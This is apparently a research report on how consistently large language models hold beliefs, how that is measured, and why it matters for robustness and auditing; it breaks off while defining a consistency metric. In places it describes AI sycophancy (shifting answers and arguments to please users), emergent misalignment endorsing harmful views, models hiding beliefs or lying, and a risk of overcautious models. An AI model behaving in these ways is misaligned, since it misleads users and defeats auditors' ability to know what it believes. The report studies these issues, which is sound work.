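# Consistency of beliefs in large language models: how it is measured, and what it does to robustness and auditability

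## What it means to say that a language model believes something

A large language model is a computer program that continues text one piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and so do software agents that write code or search the web. Many people now treat these models as a source of facts. But a model may state in one conversation that two medicines are safe to take together and deny it in the next, even though nothing relevant has changed. Researchers often say that such a model has inconsistent beliefs.

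Whether a language model can be said to believe something matters in practice. If it has something like a settled view, a user can hope that an oddly worded question will not change the view, and an auditor can hope to learn it from a limited set of tests. They have little reason for such hopes if the model merely produces whatever text fits the immediate context. Deciding which description is right requires knowing roughly how the model arrives at an answer and what would count as believing.

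### How a model arrives at an answer

A language model is an artificial neural network, a large web of simple arithmetical units. Each connection between units has a number called a weight, and the weights determine how the network turns input into output. The input is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network converts each token into a long list of numbers and revises that list through a series of layers. At each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes in information from the surrounding text, so the numbers for "bank" are different after "river" than after "loan". These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token.

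The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. This is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. In effect, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives "Canberra" a probability of 70 percent and "Sydney" 30 percent. At temperature 1, it will answer "Sydney" in about three runs out of ten. That share falls to about 16 percent at temperature 0.5 and rises to about 40 percent at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the share also approaches zero. The model's weights are the same throughout, so two conflicting answers may differ only because of random sampling.

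Answers also vary with the context, which is all the text a model has when it answers: instructions, earlier conversation, documents and the question itself. Any change to the context changes the activations, and so may change the probabilities. A document reporting that the government has moved the capital should change them, but a poem pasted above the question may also change them, even though it shouldn't.

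What the weights contain comes from training. In pretraining, developers feed the network an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token better. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe the result as an engine that continues text plausibly but cannot reliably hold a conversation. Developers then train it further, a step called fine-tuning, often on human ratings of its answers. After that the weights normally stay fixed. Whatever a model takes in during a conversation lives in the context and the activations, and it is gone when the conversation ends. (Products that seem to remember their users mostly save notes and paste them into later contexts.)

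In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein connect this division to an older one in philosophy, between standing and occurrent beliefs. A sleeping geographer still has the standing belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia, while someone thinking about that fact has an occurrent belief. They suggest that a language model's weights would hold the standing representations and its activations the occurrent ones. The division also helps with an objection they draw from the philosopher Grace Helton, who holds that nothing counts as a belief unless its owner can revise it given strong counter-evidence. Frozen weights cannot be revised this way, but activations can, because a model responds to corrections and examples in its context, even if the revision does not outlast the conversation.

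Researchers usually inspect a model's activations with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from the activations without seeing the text that produced them. In the best-known demonstration, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. They then trained probes to classify each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the activations, and the probes were wrong only 1.7 percent of the time. A result like this shows that the information is present in the activations, but not that the model relies on it. To test whether it does, researchers have to alter the activations and see how the output changes. When Li and colleagues flipped a square in the model's internal board, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered position.

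### Three accounts of belief

Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define belief as the attitude we have when we regard something as true. Most philosophers would accept this definition, but they disagree about what it takes to have that attitude. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also notes that ascribing beliefs to artificial agents is controversial. Three accounts dominate the discussion of language models, and the evidence researchers look for depends on which account they adopt.

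On the interpretationist account, a system's beliefs are whatever best predicts its behaviour, assuming it is rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of a woman who boards up her windows, makes certain phone calls and stocks up on provisions. Predicting these actions from physics would be impractical, but they are easy to predict if she believes a hurricane may be coming. Similarly, if attributing to a language model the single belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia lets an observer predict its quiz answers, the itinerary it drafts for a visit to parliament and the bets it recommends, then on this account the model has that belief. The observer doesn't need to examine the model's internals. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tests this idea experimentally by asking whether a single inferred degree of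 belief predicts a model's responses to many different prompts.

Interpretationism may attribute beliefs to too many things, since attributing beliefs even to a thermometer predicts its behaviour rather well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) therefore separates pure interpretationism, on which being interpretable is enough for having beliefs, from a version that adds background conditions. Two of interpretationism's main defenders, Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, both accepted that incompatible interpretations can fit a subject's behaviour equally well, and that in such cases there may be no fact about what the subject believes.

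According to representationalism, a system believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia if it has a stored internal state with that content, and the state is available for inference when relevant and helps steer action. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version of this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Probes and interventions supply the kind of evidence needed to test for such a state. Goldstein and Levinstein think that whether a model has beliefs is easier to settle on this account than on the interpretationist one, because researchers have complete access to a model's internals but little behavioural evidence compared with what they have for people.

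Dispositionalists hold that a belief is a pattern of tendencies, regardless of the mechanism that produces them. A model that believes Canberra is Australia's capital would tend to say so in French as well as in English, address a letter for the prime minister's office to Canberra, and flag a document that names Sydney as the capital. But these tendencies don't always show in behavior. A Muscovite who thought in 1937 that Stalin's purges were wrong had good reason to hide it, and a model whose training rewarded it for hiding a belief might likewise show no outward sign of it.

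These differences show up when a model affirms a claim in one context and denies it in another. Schwitzgebel (2022), in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective*, describes a man who sincerely says that men and women are intellectually equal but is surprised whenever a woman makes a clever remark. A representationalist can say he has two contradictory beliefs, stored in separate subsystems and retrieved under different conditions, which is roughly what philosophers call fragmented belief. Schwitzgebel, a dispositionalist, rejects this. He argues that nobody can have the overall profile of both an egalitarian and a sexist, just as nobody can be both an extravert and an introvert, so the man is in between, matching each profile in part. An interpretationist would ask whether some more detailed attribution still predicts what he does. The same pair of conflicting answers from a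 language model may therefore count as two beliefs, a partial belief, or no belief. Collecting more answers won't settle which description is right, but it can show how the conflict is patterned, and most of the practical questions depend on that.

### Conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) start from a model's internal representations, for practical reasons. Economists find out what people believe by offering them bets or by paying them more for more accurate forecasts. A language model cannot receive the money and may not care about it, but researchers can inspect its activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore ask what would make an internal state count as a belief, and propose four conditions, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

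*Accuracy* requires that the decoded state be mostly correct on questions where the model ought to know the answer. The rationale is that true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. The test can use settled facts but not disputed matters such as free will or the future of the economy, although these are often what people most want to ask about.

*Coherence* requires that the state be consistent with logic, or with the laws of probability if it comes in degrees, and that it stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence without changing its meaning. A method that reads off belief in individual sentences should also work on combinations of them, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author".

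*Uniformity* requires one method of decoding to work across subjects, from the location of cities to the size of numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein report some weak evidence that current models fail this requirement. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction in activation space that separates true from false can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities. Millière and Buckner cite later work suggesting that the Othello model relies on many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent procedure for tracking the board. A language model might track truth in the same piecemeal way. If so, Herrmann and Levinstein would grant that it has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation.

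*Use* requires that the model draw on the state to produce its output. To test this, researchers can push the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. If the model uses the state, its advice about what to carry in the rain should get worse.

A state can meet one condition for belief and fail another. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to separate true statements from false ones using a model's activations, and the probes reached high accuracy. The statements included "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly" but no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60, where guessing would score about 50. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not fix the problem. So the state the probes found met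 the accuracy condition on the original sentences but badly failed the coherence condition. It presumably tracked something that goes along with truth in simple affirmative sentences, such as being the kind of statement found in an encyclopedia. These results show that the probes failed, but not whether the model has a better representation of truth that they missed.

Coherence is not enough by itself either. Collin Burns and colleagues built a method that searches for a state that meets consistency constraints, without using labels for true and false. This is appealing because one can require a model's view of "the number of stars in the Milky Way is even" to fit with its view of the opposite without knowing the answer. But many other properties are just as coherent as truth. For example, "most Westerners believe this" behaves much like "this is true", and a search for coherence alone cannot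 distinguish them.

### Whether coherence is a fair demand

In testing, consistency means that a model's answers to the same or logically related questions agree. Coherence is stricter and requires a whole set of beliefs to obey the rules of logic and probability. It is not obvious that a language model should be held to either standard. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) explain this doubt and try to answer it.

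One reason to doubt that a pretrained language model has beliefs is that beliefs are supposed to be true. A false belief is defective simply because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. The internal states of a model fresh from pretraining serve to predict text. That text comes from millions of writers who contradict one another, so a model that captures it well should reproduce the contradictions. Requiring the model to be coherent would therefore make it worse at predicting text. People, by contrast, learn from a world that contains no contradictions, even when their evidence about it conflicts.

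Hofweber and colleagues accept this argument for models that have only had pretraining, but deny that it applies to the models people actually use. Fine-tuning can reward truthful answers. When it does, they argue, truth becomes part of the purpose of the model's internal states, and those states should therefore be logically coherent, since a claim and its negation cannot both be true.

For degrees of belief they first need a way to read a credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, from a model that only assigns probabilities to tokens. They propose to ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability of assenting replies, *as(p)*, with that of dissenting replies, *ds(p)*:

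$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model gives 60 percent probability to versions of "yes", 20 percent to versions of "no" and the rest to evasions, its credence in the claim is 60/80, or 0.75. The formula doesn't guarantee that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, so they can be incoherent. Anything that aims at accuracy has a reason to avoid this, because the philosopher James Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent rival that is more accurate whatever the truth is. Suppose the model's credence in the negation is 0.45, and credences are scored by their squared distance from the truth, where lower is better. The pair 0.75 and 0.45 scores 0.265 if the claim is true and 0.865 if it is false, while the coherent pair 0.65 and 0.35 scores 0.245 and 0.845.

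How well the reply succeeds depends on whether fine-tuning aims at truth. Hofweber and colleagues concede that human raters reward what they believe to be true, which is not quite the same as rewarding truth. Their measure of credence has critics too. Millière and Buckner report an argument by the philosophers Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street that no one has a sound way to get from the probability of a string of tokens to confidence in what the string means. The measure also covers only what a model reveals when asked, so it fails for a model that lies.

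Davidson and David Lewis treated coherence as a precondition of having beliefs. On their view, if a supposed belief fits with nothing else in its owner's outlook, an interpreter has no grounds for assigning it one content over another. Herrmann and Levinstein hold a milder version of this view. If a model accepted "seven is larger than two" and rejected "two is smaller than or equal to seven", they would not know what to say it believed. They do not require perfect coherence, since people are not perfectly coherent either.

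Both positions would deny that a thoroughly incoherent text predictor has beliefs, Hofweber and colleagues because its states do not aim at truth, and Davidson because they are not coherent. They differ over whether a fine-tuned model that contradicts itself often, but not always, is a believer with faulty beliefs or falls short of being a believer. A low consistency score alone cannot settle this. Hofweber and colleagues also note that a contradiction may be a failure to meet the aim of truth or a success at reproducing contradictory text, and that the two are hard to separate in today's models. They suggest training models from scratch on text whose coherence researchers control. In a companion study of that kind, they report, the model's probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text. They count this as evidence that the norms have some effect, although a system that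 merely copied the statistics of its text would presumably show the same result.

### Who holds the belief

Two contradictory statements reveal an inconsistency only if the same believer makes both. With a language model, the believer could be at least three things: the trained model with its fixed weights, a single running conversation (often called an instance), or a persona, which is a character the model plays, such as the helpful assistant. The boundaries between these are loose enough that *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) could train models on five different accounts of what their "I" refers to, including the weights, the instance and the whole family of related models.

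In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that "quasi-beliefs", a term that leaves open whether the beliefs are genuine, belong to virtual entities bound to conversation threads. Goldstein and Levinstein think the instability of outputs under small changes of prompt may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. One reply they think worth developing is similar to Chalmers's view: each session produces a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Another is that a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, lies behind the shifting answers, in which case conflicting answers would be evidence of lying.

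Personas further complicate what it means for a model to believe something. The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that the characters people meet in a chat are projections in the user's mind, partly because several models may together produce a single conversation; Keeling and Street (2026) examine his case. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) discusses a view on which a persona belongs to the model and persists across conversations. On that view, simultaneous conversations with one persona can contain contradictory beliefs, which is perhaps no odder than a person believing different things at different times. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined how a model's internal representation of truth changes when it plays a character with the worldview of another period. The representation shifted only part of the way toward the character's view. This result fits poorly with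 both the idea that a persona is a complete believer in its own right and the idea that it only changes what the model says.

For questions of reliability, the trained model is the natural unit to assign beliefs to, and conversations and personas are possible explanations of why its answers diverge. Developers release a set of weights, and an auditor who approves them approves every conversation and persona they can produce. Treating each conversation as a separate believer would remove conflicts between conversations by definition, but it would not help a user who had received two incompatible answers about medicines.

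In this report, a model's belief is whatever makes it treat a claim as true across its answers, inferences and choices. Using the word doesn't imply that the model is conscious, and it leaves open whether a belief is one stored state or a loose set of tendencies. A model is robust if it keeps a warranted answer when given irrelevant or misleading input, but changes it when given good evidence against it. Auditability is how well an outsider can use tests to learn what a model believes and what it will do in untested situations. A model can answer every test question correctly and still have low auditability if those answers are a poor guide to what it does elsewhere.

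## What counts as an inconsistency, and what only looks like one

Two answers from a model are inconsistent only if they ought to fit together, and that depends on how the two questions are related. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, express this in a formula. Suppose a model produces the outputs *y*₁ and *y*₂ from the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂. Let *R* be a relation between inputs, such as "these ask the same question", and *S* a relation between outputs, such as "these give the same answer". The pair then scores

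$$\phi = \mathbb{1}\left[R(x_1, x_2) \rightarrow S(y_1, y_2)\right] - 1$$

The arrow means "if ... then", and the bracket equals 1 when the conditional is true and 0 when it is false, so a consistent pair scores 0 and an inconsistent pair scores −1. A pair is inconsistent only if *R* holds for the inputs and *S* does not hold for the outputs. If *R* does not hold, the pair is consistent however much the outputs differ.

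Different choices of *R* and *S* define different kinds of inconsistency. Some changes of answer look like inconsistencies but don't fit the formula, because the tester wrongly assumed that *R* held. A model with a perfect consistency score could still be untruthful or useless. Pres and colleagues want developers to train models for consistency, but they warn that training for consistency alone could produce an overly cautious model that avoids contradiction by committing to very little.

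### Seven kinds of inconsistency

| Kind | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling variation | Identical inputs produce incompatible answers | Over ten runs, a model calls a mushroom edible seven times and poisonous three times |
| Change under rewording | Two wordings of one question produce different answers | "Is aspirin an acid?" gets a yes, "Does aspirin count as an acid?" a no |
| Change under neutral context | The answer changes when someone adds text that gives no evidence for or against any answer | A recipe pasted above the aspirin question turns the yes into a no |
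| Logical conflict | Answers to related questions cannot all be true, or the model lacks a belief that its other beliefs imply | A model says that all whales are mammals and that belugas are whales, but denies that belugas are mammals |
| Incoherent credences | Degrees of belief break the rules of probability | A model gives rain tomorrow 40 percent and rain with strong wind 50 percent |
| Drift | The answer changes between turns of one conversation, though nobody has added anything relevant | A model says that a museum opens at nine and, after some small talk, that it opens at ten |
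| Say-do mismatch | What a model states does not fit what it does | A model says that a bridge is closed, then plans a route across it |

Tests for the other kinds have to allow for sampling variation. If a model calls a mushroom edible in 70 percent of runs, a single "poisonous" after a change of wording is very weak evidence that the wording mattered. Researchers need to run both wordings many times and compare the rates. Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* that commercial models are not entirely deterministic even at temperature zero. Sampling variation is also hard to interpret as evidence about belief. A 70–30 split may reflect a steady credence of about 0.7, in which case the fault is that the flat answers hide the model's uncertainty.

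Logical conflict includes cases where a model knows a fact in only one direction. Pres and colleagues cite the "reversal curse", the finding that models trained on "A is B" fail to learn "B is A". Such a model might name Ouagadougou as the capital of Burkina Faso but be unable to say which country Ouagadougou is the capital of. If it names the wrong country, it contradicts itself. If it says it doesn't know, its answers don't contradict each other, but it lacks a belief that follows from one it already has.

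Drift differs from a change under neutral context because the model's earlier answer is still in the context, so the model contradicts a statement it could have copied. A say-do mismatch may involve what a model says about itself. If a model puts its accuracy on mathematics questions at 70 percent, Pres and colleagues would compare that figure with its results. Testers need the correct answers for this comparison, but they can find most other inconsistencies without knowing which answer is right.

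### Changes of answer that are not inconsistencies

A model should change its answer when a new context contains good evidence. A user's opinion is harder to classify because it is sometimes evidence. A nurse who reports the dose printed on a label, for example, knows something the model does not. Pres and colleagues count sycophancy, the tendency to shift answers toward what the user seems to believe, as an inconsistency because the user's preferences are irrelevant to the task. Testers can distinguish sycophancy from a response to evidence by varying how well placed the user is to know the answer. If the model shifts its answer as much for a guess as for a reading of the label, it isn't weighing evidence.

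An ambiguous question can produce two correct answers that seem to conflict. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook, so a model may answer "Is a tomato a fruit?" differently in a biology lesson and in a recipe. An evaluator can test for this by specifying the same meaning in both contexts. If the answers still differ, the ambiguity was not the cause.

A model that is assigned a role has to say what somebody else would say. If it answers no to "Does the Sun orbit the Earth?" and yes to "Answer as a medieval astronomer: does the Sun orbit the Earth?", it has done what the user asked both times. It is harder to tell whether the role affects only the wording of the answer or also what the model treats as true.

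Moral judgements often depend on circumstances. Tennant and colleagues give the example of a promise to meet a friend for coffee. A person should normally keep it, but not if they learn on the way that their child has had a medical emergency. A model that approves of breaking the promise only in the emergency has not contradicted itself, because the emergency is a morally relevant difference between the cases.

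### One question in six settings

Suppose researchers ask a model, "Can a person on the Moon see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye?" It correctly answers no. They then find six settings in which it answers yes.

The simplest test is to repeat the same prompt. When the answer is yes in two of twenty runs, the difference is sampling variation, and its rate is the baseline for judging other changes.

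Next the researchers ask whether the wall is visible "from space". The model may now be answering a different question, because space begins about 100 kilometres up and the Moon is about 384,000 kilometres away. The researchers should specify the Moon in the new wording too. If the model still says yes in more than two runs out of twenty, the wording is responsible.

Pasting a page of cooking instructions above the original question raises the rate to nine in twenty. The instructions aren't evidence about the wall, so this is a context-dependent inconsistency. To find the cause, the researchers could try other unrelated texts of the same length. If those texts all have the same effect, the length probably matters more than the content.

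In another conversation the user adds, "I'm sure it's visible, my schoolbook said so." The model says yes, but it might be deferring to the user or responding to the book, which is weak evidence because schoolbooks have repeated this myth. To test this, the researchers could have a user mention the same schoolbook but doubt it. If the model now says no, it was probably following the user earlier.

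A model instructed to answer as a schoolteacher in 1935 also answers yes, and the obvious explanation is the role. It is unclear whether the role has any effect beyond the performance. To test this, the researchers could drop the role later in the same conversation and ask the model to correct a pupil's answer sheet. If it marks "visible from the Moon" as correct, the role is still affecting its answers after the instruction has ended.

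Finally, the model writes a museum caption saying that astronauts on the Moon could see the wall. If the curator's notes contained the claim, the model may only have followed its instructions. If it writes the same caption without the notes, the caption conflicts with the model's stated belief.

### A secret that may never have existed

All of these tests assume that the model had some view to begin with. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where this is uncertain. The researchers had models play a version of twenty questions. They gave one model a list of ten numbers or ten things and told it to choose one secretly, keep to it, and answer only yes or no while a second model guessed. After every turn, they asked the first model which item it had chosen, using a separate copy of the conversation so that the reply could not influence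 later turns. They set the temperature to zero, except for some reasoning models (which write out intermediate steps before answering) whose software did not allow it.

In nearly every game, the model named a different target at least once. When the target was a number, GPT-4o changed it in 43 percent of turns and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in every turn. When it was a thing, the rates ranged from 11 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6 with reasoning to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 without reasoning. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better. The yes-or-no answers were still often consistent. Another model, acting as judge, found no contradictions in the number games of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

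Luo and colleagues describe this as a drift in the model's internal belief, hidden behind answers that remain consistent. But the model may never have chosen a target, since the visible conversation doesn't record a choice. A model could in principle store one in the activations for the opening instructions, which attention makes available later, but the game doesn't require it. The model can answer "Is it above 50?" without having chosen a number and, if someone asks for the target, name any item that fits the answers so far. A person who only pretended to have thought of a number could play the same way. There would then be no earlier belief for the new one to conflict with. The inconsistency would instead be a say-do mismatch, because the model played as if it had chosen a target when it had not.

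To decide between these explanations, researchers could check whether the target named at the start predicts the model's later yes-or-no answers better than the other candidates do. The published drift rates do not settle this, but a training experiment in the same paper gives a hint. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B, on 1,009 game dialogues. When they penalised changes from the probabilities the model first gave the ten candidates, the share of turns in which the target changed fell from 37 to 14 percent, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. When they instead used the standard training objective for the replies in the side branch, the target still changed in 32 percent of turns, but the share of games with a contradiction fell from 100 to 14 percent. If the named target had been guiding the model's answers, making it more stable should also have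 made them more consistent. It did not, so the named target seems to fail the condition of use, which requires a belief to help produce the model's output.

The shifting targets are weak evidence that the model's factual beliefs are unstable, because the experiment covered one small model playing one game, and a secret number is an unusual thing to believe. Training gives a model plenty of material about the capital of Australia before anyone asks, but none about which number it will choose. The shifts do show that asking a model what it has in mind can create an answer that was not there before. Luo and colleagues say that writing the choice into the context prevents the drift, but they report no figures.

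### Whether a character's claims become the model's own

In role-play, a model may have a stable view and state a different one on request. For *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black chose characters whose mistakes are known from history. Charles Darwin would have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves and rejected the claim that the Sun orbits the Earth. Both claims are false, so if a model playing Darwin treats the first as truer than the second, the character is the likely reason. The researchers wrote 120 statements of each type for each of 15 characters, ten historical people and five typical figures of a period.

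They had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and the smaller Qwen 3 8B take on the characters. The lightest methods were a written instruction and up to 32 biographical questions and answers in the context. They also fine-tuned the models on 300 answers in character. In a longer procedure, called Open Character Training, they trained a model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on its own descriptions of itself in that role. For comparison, they studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here mostly bad medical advice, leads a model to endorse harmful views on many other subjects.

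Probes trained on 800 true and 800 false statements then scored each claim on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. In two further tests, the researchers had the model assert a false claim. In one, they replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" to see if the model would stand by the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The results for Llama were as follows.

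| Training | Shift in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

(For emergent misalignment, the probe figure covers claims that deny or excuse historical atrocities, and the other two cover a wider set of claims.)

After training on 300 answers, the model gave the character's identity in 98 percent of replies to questions about who it was, but it hardly treated the character's errors as true. In one published exchange, the model playing Darwin asserts that the aether exists. When challenged, it withdraws the claim while staying in character, explaining that Darwin was no physicist. Models trained this way defended true claims from the character's period 65 percent of the time, so they were not just ready to back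 down. Written instructions and biographical examples also changed what the model said, with little change in the probe results. In these cases, a character's false claim only looks like an inconsistency in belief.

Open Character Training is harder to classify. It made Llama defend the character's errors about as often as emergent misalignment made it defend harmful falsehoods, but it shifted the probe score less than half as much. The researchers acknowledge that the probes may track likelihood instead of belief. After training on 300 answers, the falsehoods that the characters would have accepted scored 0.43, up by only 0.05, so they must have scored about 0.38 beforehand, well above the average false statement. This suggests that the probes respond partly to how plausible a claim sounds. However, a claim's score did weakly predict whether the model would defend it, with the rate rising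 from about 7 percent for low-scoring claims to 27 percent for high-scoring ones.

Fine-tuning also changes the weights, so beliefs that differ before and after training belong to two different models. The trained model would be inconsistent only if it gave one answer in the role and another outside it. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes such a case. After training on documents stating that Qwen3 believes a certain falsehood, the model acted as if it believed the falsehood only when its instructions identified it as Qwen3. But Qwen3 is the model's own name, so this may not be a role at all. *Role-playing vs Self-modelling* records a related disagreement between Chalmers, who holds that Claude "realizes" the assistant character instead of playing it, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who points out that the same model can just as easily write John F. Kennedy's side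 of a conversation.

If the helpful assistant is itself a role, testers have no role-free answers to compare with, but they can ask whether the user requested the role. A user who asks for Darwin's opinion knows what kind of answer to expect. If a name in hidden instructions changes the answer to an ordinary question, the inconsistency is real, whatever the probes show. It need not be a lie, because a model that contradicts itself across contexts may have adopted different beliefs, according to the researchers' summary. A lie detector that assumes one fixed set of beliefs would misread such a model.

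### When moral inconsistency is reasonable

People often disagree about which circumstances are relevant to a moral question, so they also disagree about which changes of verdict are inconsistencies. In *Position: Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent* (ICML 2026), Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues question the common assumption that models should always be morally consistent. They distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that violating each one is sometimes both justified and desirable. They treat consistency as a defeasible norm, a default that a model may depart from if recognisable moral or contextual reasons justify the departure and the model makes those reasons transparent.

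Stenseke and colleagues therefore object to benchmarks that treat moral consistency as good without qualification. *TrolleyBench*, for example, scores how often models contradict themselves when a dilemma comes with clarifying or contradictory follow-ups. *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps a stable stance on controversial issues across differently framed pairs of prompts. Stenseke and colleagues would prefer evaluations that allow for a plurality of values and examine how a model reaches its verdict. Pres co-wrote both their paper and the one that urges developers to train for consistency. The two positions are compatible, because Pres and colleagues do not ask for perfect consistency and allow a model to answer differently for users who have stated different values.

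The philosopher Queloz (2025) gives a deeper reason to expect moral inconsistency. Values, unlike factual truths, can conflict, and moral questions may not form a single system with one right answer to each. This supports tolerating such inconsistency in models, but Queloz also concludes that the less systematic a domain is, the less people can rely on a model to do their practical thinking for them. Models' answers do seem to depend on how clear a case is. Shi and Scherrer (2024), in *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios*, found that models tended to agree with people in clear cases, while most showed uncertainty in ambiguous ones.

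Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, take a stricter view. They argue that even rival moral theories require some consistency. Duty-based ethics needs rules that apply to everyone, utilitarianism needs stable preferences, and virtue ethics needs integrity of character. They asked three small open models to judge a scenario from within one of these theories, using three versions of each question. They then translated the replies into formal logic and looked for contradictions between pairs of replies. The contradiction rate ranged from negligible to 78 percent, depending on the theory and the scenario. These figures are hard to interpret because the versions deliberately raised slightly different moral tensions, some of which may have justified a different verdict.

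The main objection to reasonable inconsistency is that a fluent model can give a plausible reason for almost any pair of verdicts, and the reason it gives may not be what changed the verdict. Tennant and colleagues found evidence of this when they simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro). Irrelevant remarks about things like the weather made little difference. But reversing the order of the arguments for and against an action changed the verdict in 13 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the model, and spreading the arguments over several messages changed it in 10 to 24 percent. Some of these changes may be due to randomness, because they fixed only a single random seed for each model. When users said what they thought they should do, judgements moved toward that view by up to 6.5 percent on average,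 and the models also adjusted their supporting arguments to suit the user.

Transparency is therefore too weak a condition unless somebody checks the stated reason. Pres and colleagues describe a test of a model's written reasoning that would work here. The tester changes the factor the model called decisive and sees whether the answer changes accordingly. If a model excuses a broken promise because of a child's medical emergency, it should stop excusing it when the emergency is removed. With the emergency restored, the model should reach the same verdict regardless of which argument comes first or what the user hopes to hear.

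An exception that passes both checks is arguably not an inconsistency, because the model is consistently following a more detailed rule, "keep promises except in an emergency". Queloz has harder cases in mind, where two values conflict and no rule ranks them. In those cases a model might defensibly give different verdicts on different occasions, but a user who sees only one verdict would be misled unless also told that the opposite one was defensible.

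## Measuring whether an answer survives a change of wording or context

A single pair of conflicting answers shows that a model can contradict itself, but gives little evidence of how often or why it does. Researchers therefore ask a model many questions, each in many versions, and compare the answers statistically. They may reword the question, or keep its wording and add neutral context, such as an unrelated recipe.

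### How the measurement works

Most researchers take their questions from benchmarks, which are published sets of questions with known answers. Measuring consistency doesn't require the known answers, but they let researchers check whether consistent answers also tend to be right. Multiple-choice questions are the easiest to score, though they allow only a few different answers. For open questions, another language model usually judges whether answers such as "1889" and "the late 1880s" count as the same.

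A language model usually writes the variants, since a large study may need hundreds of thousands of them, but a rewording can change the question. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini to write paraphrases and discarded any that shared 80 percent or more of its words with the original, because a change of punctuation tests very little. They then had GPT-4.1 mini judge whether each paraphrase asked for exactly the same information, and had a second model check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed that the two questions asked the same thing in 92 to 98 percent of cases, depending on the benchmark.

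To collect answers, Faghih and colleagues used deterministic decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable token, so each version needs only one run. This largely removes sampling variation, but it also distorts the size of the changes. The answer flips if a rewording lowers the probability of "yes" from 51 to 49 percent, but not if it lowers it from 95 to 55 percent. Sampling each version many times at an ordinary temperature shows how large both changes are, but takes far more computation.

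Finally, the researchers compare the two sets of answers and allow for the variation that the unchanged prompt shows anyway.

### A worked example

Take the earlier question about seeing the Great Wall of China from the Moon. Asked on its own, it got a wrong "yes" in two of twenty runs. With a page of cooking instructions above it, it got a "yes" in nine of twenty. A simple distance between the two sets is half the sum of the differences in each answer's share:

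$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.90 - 0.55| + |0.10 - 0.45|\right) = 0.35$$

The distance is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no answer in common. Here 35 percent of the answers would have to change to turn one set into the other. Subtracting the distance from 1 gives a consistency of 0.65.

But two batches of runs rarely match exactly, even when the prompt is the same. Suppose the researchers ask the plain question another twenty times and get "yes" four times. The distance between the two plain batches is then 0.10. Subtracting this baseline leaves 0.25 as the effect of the recipe.

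That correction is rough, because random scatter doesn't simply add to a real effect. A sounder check is to pool the answers from the first plain batch and the recipe batch, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups of twenty. A gap as wide as two against nine appears in about 3 percent of these splits, so the recipe probably made a difference. With only five runs of each version, the researchers could hardly have detected it.

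### Cross-Contextual Consistency

The most complete measure of this kind is Cross-Contextual Consistency, or C3, which Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, compare to cross-examining a witness. They define it as one minus a distance:

$$C3 = 1 - d(P_0, P_1)$$

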